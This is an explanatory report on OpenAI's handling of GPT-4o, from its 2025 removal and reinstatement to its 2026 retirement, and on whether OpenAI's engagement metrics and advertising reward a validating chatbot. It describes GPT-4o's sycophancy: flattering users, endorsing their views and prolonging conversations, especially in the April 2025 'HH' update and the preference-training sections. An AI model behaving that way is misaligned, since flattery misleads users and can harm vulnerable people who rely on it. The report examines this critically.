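# The GPT-4o reinstatement and OpenAI's claim not to optimize ChatGPT for engagement

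## What happened to GPT-4o, and when?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, and for more than a year it was the model most people used in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. Users knew it for its warmth and, increasingly, for its flattery. OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, and within about a day the company promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI permanently removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

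Three days before the switch to GPT-5, OpenAI published a statement that it does not judge ChatGPT by how long people spend in it. The quick return of a model as agreeable as GPT-4o raises the question of whether commercial pressure keeps such models on sale, whatever a company says about its aims. Answering that question requires knowing the exact order of events, but press accounts differ by a day or two. OpenAI's own logs and the public posts of its chief executive, Sam Altman, establish most of the dates.

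### GPT-4o as the default model

A default model is the one that answers when the user has not picked another. Subscribers could pick another from OpenAI's "model picker", a menu at the top of the chat window. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe GPT-4o at its launch as about as intelligent as its predecessor, GPT-4, and much faster. Free users had it from the start, though ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would fully replace GPT-4 in ChatGPT on 30 April.

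Most people never used the menu to switch models. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that many users had stayed with GPT-4o, by then over a year old, and so had not tried the more capable models OpenAI had released since. Their experience of ChatGPT was mostly of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI admitted that it could not say exactly how the August 2024 update changed the model's answers, only that experiments and feedback had shown that users tended to prefer them. The January 2025 update moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and made the model use emojis more freely. The March 2025 update was meant to make it feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

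Two methods lie behind a remark like that. In preference training, a developer collects people's judgments of which answers they like better and trains the model towards the kind of answer they choose. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. One thing it can compare is daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day. (The figure of 700 million ChatGPT users that Willison cites for August 2025 is a weekly count.)

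Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. OpenAI's definition, in its release notes for 15 August 2025, is narrower: "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". Read literally, this leaves out a model that endorses a user's false belief in a tone the user finds sincere. GPT-4o had been sycophantic by either definition. On 29 April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had released four days earlier, because the answers had become too agreeable.

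### The switch to GPT-5

GPT-5 began to reach ChatGPT accounts on Thursday 7 August 2025 as the new default for all logged-in users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes it as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chooses which one answers each question. The router was supposed to make the model menu largely unnecessary. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing. Many users disliked the loss of control that came with the router. OpenAI partly retreated from the idea on 11 December 2025, when it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan.

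OpenAI removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, on the day GPT-5 arrived. According to the 7 August notice that Willison quotes, existing GPT-4o conversations would now open in GPT-5. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. Because the rollout was gradual, people lost GPT-4o at different times. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reported on 8 August that some accounts still did not have the new model.

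Only free users and Plus subscribers lost GPT-4o outright. According to BGR's *How To Use GPT-4o In ChatGPT If You Hate The GPT-5 Upgrade*, OpenAI had said before the backlash that Pro, Team and Enterprise subscribers would be able to reach older models through a "legacy models" setting. This exception is not in the notice that Willison quotes, so it is unclear how many of those subscribers knew about it. Enterprise customers and universities on the Edu plan had not yet received GPT-5.

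Not every complaint from the first 24 hours after GPT-5's launch is evidence of attachment to GPT-4o. Altman wrote on 8 August that the router had been broken for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". MacRumors reported that users were also complaining about short replies and about hitting their message limits too soon.

### The reinstatement

Altman agreed to bring back GPT-4o on Friday 8 August, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reports that Altman answered that the company was "working on something now". Shortly before noon in California, he wrote, "we are going to bring it back for plus users". He added that OpenAI would watch how much people used the model in deciding how long to support it.

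In a longer post on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced the same day, Altman repeated the promise ("We will let Plus users choose to continue to use 4o") and the condition about usage. He also doubled the number of GPT-5 messages that Plus subscribers could send, and promised to show users more clearly which model was answering them. The promise to restore GPT-4o therefore dates from 8 August, about a day after the removal, and it covered only Plus subscribers and set no end date.

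OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying users in two steps. Over the weekend of 9 and 10 August, the model became available to Plus subscribers, but only to those who switched on "Show legacy models" in their settings, as Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* describes. No other old model came back for them at that point. Then, on Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced: "4o is back in the model picker for all paid users by default." He added that if OpenAI ever removed it, "we will give plenty of notice". OpenAI's release notes list the change under the same date.

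Some press accounts date this second step to 13 August. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*, shows Altman's post with that date, while SiliconANGLE, writing on the 13th, places it on Tuesday the 12th. Time zones probably explain the difference, since an evening post in California is dated the next day in Europe. Gülen also reports a similar commitment from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who told The Verge that removing GPT-4o without an interim arrangement had been an oversight and that OpenAI would stop withdrawing older models without warning.

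According to VentureBeat, "all paid users" meant subscribers to Plus ($20 a month), Team ($30) and Pro ($200), along with Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that older models are available in Enterprise and Edu workspaces only if someone turns on a setting. ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription that OpenAI launched in India on 18 August and later sold in many other countries, does not include legacy models such as GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's help page for the plan.

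Free users never got GPT-4o back after OpenAI removed it on 7 August. SiliconANGLE put ChatGPT's audience at around 700 million people a week, of whom only a small fraction paid, so most people who had used GPT-4o as their default lost it permanently.

Subscribers who regained GPT-4o did not always get its answers. From September 2025, OpenAI used the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models. On 3 October it began sending them to an updated version of GPT-5's fast model instead. OpenAI wrote in its notes that this applied whenever a user had selected a "non-reasoning model", a category that includes GPT-4o. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive a reply from GPT-5 when the conversation was most emotional, although ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

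### The retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that its newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on that date, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, which was short by its own standards in ChatGPT. It had given 20 days for GPT-4, a model that far fewer people had mourned, and in May 2026 it would give 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, both of which only subscribers could use. Altman never said how many days he meant by "plenty of notice", though 15 days was more than in August, when OpenAI gave none.

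Business (formerly Team), Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, ChatGPT's voice and image features were unaffected. Those features run on models that have a similar base to GPT-4o but are separate from the text model people had been talking to.

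### The developer interface

These changes applied only to the ChatGPT app. OpenAI also sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send text to a model and receive the reply. The API has a separate timetable, and nothing happened to GPT-4o there in August 2025. Willison thought some determined ChatGPT users might move to other companies' chat apps that offered GPT-4o through the API.

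API customers choose among numbered versions, most of which carry the date OpenAI froze them. OpenAI calls a version "deprecated" once it announces an end date, but the version keeps working until OpenAI shuts it down. The dates for the main text versions of GPT-4o come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and, for the most recent entries, from the current list it publishes for developers.

| API version | Notice given | Shutdown |
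|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (the original) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

Two versions of GPT-4o are still in service in early December 2026 and are due to be shut down in about six weeks. OpenAI shut down the specialized preview versions for live speech in May 2026 and the one for web search in July. A transcription model with GPT-4o in its name is due to remain available until 26 February 2027.

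The first row of the table, chatgpt-4o-latest, matters most to anyone who missed the model in ChatGPT, because it followed the version in the app. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o's manner in March 2025, it released the result to developers under that name and said that a dated version would follow. OpenAI's lists show no dated general-purpose text version later than November 2024. The two remaining versions are therefore older than the GPT-4o that people lost in August 2025, and their answers may well feel different. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the closest version, from the API four days after it retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

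That timing has caused some confusion. VentureBeat reported the November 2025 notice as the end of all API access to GPT-4o, but it covered only one version. In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI said that there were no changes in the API "at this time". This was accurate in that OpenAI announced nothing new, but a reader could easily have missed that chatgpt-4o-latest would be removed from the API in less than three weeks.

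OpenAI's written policy for developers is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the original GPT-4o but is giving three for the last two versions, and its list includes no reason for the shorter period. In October 2026, a poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the January shutdown comes "without required notice". Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team.

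## What exactly does OpenAI say it does not optimize for?

OpenAI has said several times since August 2025 that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent, meaning the minutes a person spends in the product. Time spent is only one part of engagement, which is how much people use a product. Engagement also includes return rate, the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI has not made the same claim about return rate, which it openly tracks.

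### The wording

OpenAI first set out its position in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025. The word "optimizing" appears only in the title. OpenAI wrote that "instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks" it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Cares more" ranks one measure above the others, and OpenAI did not say that it ignores time spent or has stopped recording it. It almost certainly still records it, because the same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and software can send those only if it times the session.

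"We also pay attention to whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly," OpenAI continued, because people come back to things they find useful. It said a user whom ChatGPT really helps will want to "subscribe for the long haul". The company had therefore set aside minutes and clicks but kept finished tasks, return visits and subscriptions as signs of success. Return visits and subscriptions are easy to count, but it is much harder to establish whether people got what they came for. OpenAI described its work on that only in general terms, as improving how it measures usefulness over the long term. A company in this position will probably rely more on the measures it can count easily, whatever order it lists them in.

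*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that three months later OpenAI was describing its aim with a broader phrase, "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the reporters that ChatGPT is meant to help users thrive, and repeated the August sentence about return visits almost word for word. "Healthy" implies that OpenAI would rather avoid an unhealthy kind of engagement, but Wong's quoted remarks don't explain how the company tells the two apart.

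OpenAI made the claim most flatly when it set out its approach to advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January 2026, Fidji Simo, then head of the company's applications business, listed five principles for running ads. The last, "Long-term value", begins, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Simo then promised to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The statement is stronger than the August wording because it drops "care more", but it is also narrower because it omits clicks. Simo did not mention return visits at all.

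The company has not repeated the line every time it has described its principles. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the start of ads on 9 February. Its list of things that "will always remain true" covers independent answers, private conversations and user control, but the post does not mention time spent. Nor does OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August. These omissions are weak evidence of a change of mind, since both posts refer back to the January principles, and OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* still carried the line in October 2026.

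### Four meanings of "optimize"

To optimize for something is to choose whatever yields the most of it. A chatbot company makes such choices when it trains a model, decides which version to release, and sets goals for its staff. Its sources of income give it reasons to choose one way or another. OpenAI has never said which of these its claim covers, so it is unclear what exactly the claim means and what would disprove it.

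**The training objective.** During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model to raise a score. If "optimize" refers to that score, OpenAI is claiming that the score includes neither minutes of use nor any proxy for them, such as conversation length. A description of the score that included either one would refute the claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that it included either. They describe a different fault in the sycophantic update of April 2025, in which OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation: "We focused too much on short-term feedback". A model trained this way can learn to flatter users without being rewarded for keeping them talking.

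**The release test.** OpenAI makes many candidate versions of an update and releases one. On this reading, the claim is that OpenAI never chooses a version because people spend more time with it, and records of a launch decision made on that basis would refute it. Choosing between versions can shape a model even when the training is sound. Suppose that engineers make twenty versions that differ by chance in how warmly they write, and release the one that brings the most people back. If people come back for warmth, the chosen version will usually be one of the warmer ones. After several rounds, ChatGPT will be much warmer, even though no training score rewarded warmth. This worry is realistic, because four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the April 2025 update had done well on daily return before OpenAI released it.

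OpenAI's claim could be about **team targets**, meaning that no team has the job of increasing the time users spend in ChatGPT. A planning memo or bonus scheme with that goal would refute it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an October 2025 goal of raising daily active users by 5%. That goal wouldn't refute the claim, because it concerns the number of users rather than their time. It would refute a promise not to pursue engagement of any kind, but OpenAI has made no such promise. The closest it came was saying in August that its goal "isn't to hold your attention".

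In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview from March 2026, the host asked Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, to divide 100 points among the measures on his dashboard by importance. Turley chose long-term retention, the share of people who are still using ChatGPT months later, and said "I would put all my points there". A minute earlier, he had said that there was no single thing to optimize for. He also said that he looks at weekly users in particular, because he wants to know whether people are coming back.

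The claim could be about **what earns the money**, meaning that OpenAI does not earn more when people stay longer. Accounts showing that income per user rises with minutes would count against it. This stretches the phrase "we do not optimize", since income is a reason for a choice rather than a choice itself. But most people who doubt the claim have money in mind, and this is where the facts have changed most. A subscriber pays the same each month for ten minutes of chat or for fifty hours, and the fifty hours cost OpenAI far more in computing. Subscription income depends on customers not cancelling, so as long as subscriptions were OpenAI's only income from ChatGPT, extra minutes were mainly an expense.

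### A worked example

Suppose that OpenAI tests two versions of a model on groups of 100 users each, with these invented results.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return each day | 50 | 60 |
| Minutes each of them spends | 30 | 20 |
| Total minutes a day | 1,500 | 1,200 |

A team that judges by whether users return will release B, even though A does better on time spent. That team can truthfully say that it did not optimize for time spent, since it gave up a fifth of the total minutes.

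A team with only the figures in the table could not tell why B won, because two different explanations would produce identical figures. B may be better at searching the web, so people get their answers faster and come back with more questions. In that case, B is the product OpenAI described in August 2025. Or B may agree with people and praise their ideas, so they come back more often for approval. In that case, the company has favoured flattery without optimizing for time spent.

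The example works only because B's visits are shorter. If B's users stayed for 25 minutes, the totals would be equal (60 × 25 = 1,500), and if they stayed longer, B's total would be higher. A team that judges by return will therefore also increase total time, unless visits shorten by more than a sixth. I expect return visits and total time to rise together more often than not, which would leave OpenAI's claim literally true while ChatGPT took up more of people's day.

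### Does coming back show that ChatGPT is useful?

OpenAI defends its interest in return visits by arguing that people come back because ChatGPT helped them last time. Turley makes the same case for retention. He told BG2Pod that if enough people are still coming back after three months, "you're really solving their problems", and revenue follows.

Some of what Turley described supports his claim. When people used ChatGPT mostly for work, usage fell at weekends and in the summer, as one would expect if people open it when they have a task. His host also showed him a chart, based on third-party data, in which the share of users still active falls at first and then rises as people who had left come back. Dependence does not easily explain that rise, because these people had managed without ChatGPT for weeks or months. Turley attributes the rise to the long time people take to discover everything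 they can delegate to ChatGPT, and to web search in particular, which gave them a reason to open it every day.

But people also return to what they depend on, and OpenAI had evidence of this before it wrote the August statement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the autumn of 2024, its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and to follow 981 people for a month while they used it daily. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not establish that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may turn to it more. The finding also concerns the amount of use, not return rate. It is still a serious problem for OpenAI's argument, because heavy use in that study was not a sign that a person was doing well, whatever the cause.

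OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that "often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," and the same is true of fewer visits. One of its examples was a person who wants to understand lab results. If ChatGPT explains them well, the person sees a doctor and may not open the app again for weeks. Someone who asks every night whether their partner still loves them opens it daily. A team that measured success by daily return would rate the second person's use above the first's.

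A longer window helps a little. Both people will probably come back within three months, so a team that uses Turley's measure has less reason to prefer the anxious one. But the return rate alone would still not distinguish them, so OpenAI would need another measure as well, such as asking people a month later how the advice turned out, or looking for signs of emotional reliance, meaning dependence on a chatbot that displaces other relationships or harms a person's well-being.

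OpenAI can do at least some of this. After it released GPT-5, its safety team studied a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". OpenAI's public statements contain no rule for what happens when a new version makes users both return more and grow more attached. "Healthy engagement" means something different from engagement only if OpenAI would refuse to release that version.

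### What advertising changes

Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to want people to use ChatGPT more that it did not have when it relied on subscriptions. OpenAI shows ads to adults on the Free and Go plans, in a unit below ChatGPT's reply, and tells advertisers they can pay by the view or by the click. Each additional reply is another place for an ad. In the worked example, if ChatGPT gives one reply every two minutes, version A produces 750 replies a day and version B produces 600. Version A would earn more from advertisers who pay by the view, while version B would probably earn more from subscriptions.

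Two facts loosen the link between minutes and money. In most campaigns, as OpenAI reported in August 2026, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. A long chat in which nobody wants to buy anything earns little from them. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about mental health and other sensitive topics, so the emotional conversations that most worry its critics should earn it nothing directly, provided that its filters recognize them. (It is a little awkward that OpenAI rejected "clicks" in August 2025 as a measure of success and was selling them within a year. A click on an ad is not quite what it was talking about then, though.)

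Some commentators doubt that OpenAI will keep to the principle. An opinion column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls the time-spent pledge the hardest of the five to keep. It cites Meta, which reported that user engagement rose 8% and advertising revenue 22% in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures don't establish how much of the revenue came from the engagement, but the financial incentive is clear. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, offered a "cynic's take" on the same principle, predicting that OpenAI will instead optimize for retention, then for conversion, then for revenue per user. Optimizing for retention is close to what Turley said about his own priorities, though he thinks it is good for users.

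The best-known critic is Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day the ads began, and gave her reasons in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Hitzig does not object to advertising as such and expects the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. She worries about later ones, because she thinks that dependence on advertising income will give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites the precedent of Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then gradually broke both promises under pressure from a business that rewarded engagement.

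Her most serious charge is that the principles may already be weakening, but her evidence is second-hand. "It has been reported", she writes, that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. Although she worked at OpenAI, she does not say she saw this herself, so her essay does not independently confirm the press reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* drops the qualification and presents the charge as fact.

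Hitzig also describes the principle differently from OpenAI, saying that the company may not optimize engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue". Simo's sentence was about time spent, whatever the motive. If OpenAI tries to increase daily active users, it goes against the spirit of the principle as Hitzig understands it, but not against OpenAI's published wording.

Neither The Decoder nor SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports any reply from OpenAI to Hitzig. Sam Altman had defended the ads the week before she resigned, but he was responding to a television commercial by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, in which ads interrupt people's private conversations with an AI. "We would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them," he said. His response addressed how ads look, while Hitzig was concerned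 with how they affect the company's incentives over several years. Asad Awan, who runs OpenAI's advertising business, came closer to addressing her concern on the company's podcast. He ranked users' trust above revenue, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT's ad revenue has since grown from an annual rate of $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers use the platform, up from 20,000 in late August. Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income, which the company expects to reach about $35 billion for all of 2026.

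They also fall well short of its goals, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives as $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The ad business was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year as late as November, so it cannot have taken in $2.5 billion by the end of December. OpenAI will be under pressure to find more places for ads, and Hitzig's prediction was about what a company does under such pressure.

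Ad revenue cannot have paid for GPT-4o directly, because OpenAI shows no ads on the plans that still included the model after August 2025. It began testing ads four days before it retired GPT-4o.

### Could an outsider check?

Anthropic's commercial ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anyone who uses Claude can easily check that promise, but it covers only one source of income. It doesn't cover how Anthropic trains its models, how it picks which version to release or what goals its teams have. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so it has the same reason as OpenAI to want customers who keep coming back. Hitzig adds that Claude has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, which makes the promise easier for Anthropic to make.

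OpenAI's claim is much harder to test because it concerns how OpenAI uses data on time spent in ChatGPT. Advisor Perspectives calls the pledge "difficult to measure", but the time itself is easy to measure, and outside firms can estimate it by tracking a sample of users. (OpenAI hired one such firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and later bought it.) If people spend more time in ChatGPT next year, that could be because OpenAI tried to increase time spent, because it tried to get users to return, or because the product got better. Researchers can likewise test whether a model flatters people or tries to prolong a conversation, but not whether anyone at OpenAI chose that behavior to increase engagement.

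The training score, the release tests and the team targets are in internal records. The public knows about them largely from employees who talked to reporters, often anonymously, and from what executives choose to say in interviews. Lawsuits may reveal more, because plaintiffs in American courts can demand a company's documents, and five families had sued OpenAI for wrongful death by November 2025.

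Hitzig proposes a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding powers, which she contrasts with "a blog post of principles". Those powers would cover the use of people's conversations for advertising, what counts as a material change of policy, and what users are told. To check the claim about time spent, the board would also need to see the results of the A/B tests and the reasons for each release.

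CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Before it can sell them, OpenAI must publish a prospectus, for which it is legally liable and in which companies usually disclose the measures of use their managers rely on. If the prospectus gives daily or weekly users but not the minutes they spend, that will be consistent with what OpenAI has said since August 2025. It will also show investors that the measure to watch is how many users return.

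## Do OpenAI's measures of use reward a more validating chatbot?

OpenAI's measures of use probably do reward a more validating chatbot, as long as the flattery is not too obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with people too readily, largely because the users who tried it first had liked it. In later experiments, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot were more inclined to use it again than people who talked to a critical one. But those experiments mostly recorded what people said they would do, and OpenAI has not published figures on how a model's manner affects how often users return.

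### What decided the April 2025 release

Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues objected when OpenAI began in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. They were used to judging a project by how impressive the research was, and asked why it mattered whether anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

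That month, engineers built many candidate versions of an update to GPT-4o. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. Since these had all scored well already, users' reactions were the main thing left to separate them. The winner was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

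HH then went to Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. A member of the team told the reporters that HH seemed off because it did too much to prolong the conversation and validated people in over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

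OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), confirms much of this. It explains that A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns". OpenAI admits that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that it launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

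The employees said the tone team had identified sycophancy as the problem, but OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI did not disclose which usage patterns favored HH, so the claim about users returning daily depends on the four unnamed employees.

That gap matters because a user who likes an answer may not come back the next day. In both accounts, users' approval outweighed the doubts of OpenAI's own experts. Only the employees said that the return rate was also higher for HH, and they did not say how much it influenced the decision. If OpenAI chose HH partly for its return rate, it optimized for return by using it as a release test, which its public statements have never ruled out.

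HH's result doesn't prove that flattery brought people back, either. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and gave it fresher data, and either change could make someone open the app more often. When two versions differ in several ways, an A/B test can show which one did better but not which difference was responsible.

### User comparisons in training

OpenAI was using people's preferences well before the release test. The fullest description is in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). People involved in training GPT-4o told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they chose. OpenAI turned those choices into training data. Staff called the method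 LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

Prerelease versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put the same question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. This shows that a company can gain a lot of approval by changing how a model answers, without much improving its scores on those tests. The changes people liked may not have been flattery, since clearer writing or a tidier layout would also win comparisons.

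Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular, according to people who worked on the model.

According to the same reporting, the method had a large effect on growth. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the rise in daily active users was "like a 'wow' bump". Staff could see GPT-4o's contribution on internal dashboards, and the company promoted it in Slack and at staff meetings. A second Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima carried in February 2026, reports that people involved in training credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in both 2024 and 2025.

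These people were well placed to know, but they spoke anonymously and the figures behind their remarks are not public. GPT-4o was also much faster than GPT-4 and available to free users from the first day, so a rise in use after its launch doesn't show how much its personality mattered. OpenAI could measure that with an A/B test of two versions that differ only in personality, and it may well have run such tests.

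### The memos of late 2025

OpenAI told the Journal that after HH it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight. To deal with sycophancy, it had also declared a "code orange", an internal alarm that moves staff onto an urgent problem. In October 2025 Turley declared another code orange, this time about growth.

Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about his message. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included the 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

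Of everything reported from inside OpenAI, this comes closest to a manager saying that people used the chatbot less when it was less validating. It still falls short, because the reporters paraphrase the remark about the safer version, and "not connecting" might mean that people found it dull or unhelpful. OpenAI could also pursue a target for daily users by making replies faster rather than warmer.

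Altman went further in early December, when he declared a "code red" over competition from Google. According to Schechner and colleagues, he wrote in a memo that the top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and gave topping rankings like LM Arena as an example. The reporters explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. In their view, Altman was asking for more of the data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, believing that OpenAI had dealt with its worst effects.

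The quoted parts of the memo don't mention warmth or agreement. User signals can also make answers more accurate, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI pointed out in May. The reference to LM Arena is more worrying because GPT-4o had excelled there without matching gains in science or reasoning. Staff who were told to top that ranking therefore had a reason to repeat what had worked for GPT-4o.

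An Associated Press report in Newsday lists other aims of the memo that have little to do with flattery: speed, reliability and personalization. Personalization lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user, and some doctors told the Journal that it may have worsened some users' mental health problems. Altman also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, which suggests that keeping users mattered more to him at that moment than earning money from them. Fortune (2025) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, played down the code red as a routine way for a business to sharpen its focus. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable".

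OpenAI reportedly had a more ambitious goal for the same period. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dismissed the report as "prime clickbait" and said the business was doing well.

The table separates what OpenAI has acknowledged from what depends on unnamed people.

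| Claim | Who made it | Has OpenAI confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has tracked how often people use ChatGPT since early 2023 | Nick Turley | Yes |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the April 2025 update | OpenAI | Yes |
| Users' reactions outweighed expert testers' doubts about that update | OpenAI and employees | Yes |
| HH brought users back daily more often | Four unnamed employees | Only that A/B tests include "usage patterns" |
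| Millions of user comparisons helped train GPT-4o | Unnamed people involved in training | Only that it considers whether users like the answers |
| GPT-4o caused big jumps in daily users | Unnamed people involved in training | No |
| The October 2025 memo set a goal of 5% more daily users | Reporters who interviewed employees | No |
| The December 2025 memo asked for "better use of user signals" | Reporters who quote the memo | Only that there was a code red |

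### How a slight preference becomes a habit of agreeing

A company can end up with a sycophantic model without anyone deciding to build one. The process starts with a user who sees two answers and picks one. Most of the time people choose the answer that is clearer or more useful, but they also lean slightly towards the one that agrees with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found this lean in existing preference data, where people were more likely to choose answers that matched their own views. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common form of preference training.)

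A developer cannot ask a person about every answer a model might give. In the usual form of RLHF, it trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

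Suppose two answers are equally good, but A agrees with the user and B does not, and 55% of people choose A. The reward model fitted to those choices will score A about 0.2 higher than B, because ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2. The difference is small, and a developer who looked through a sample of the choices might miss it.

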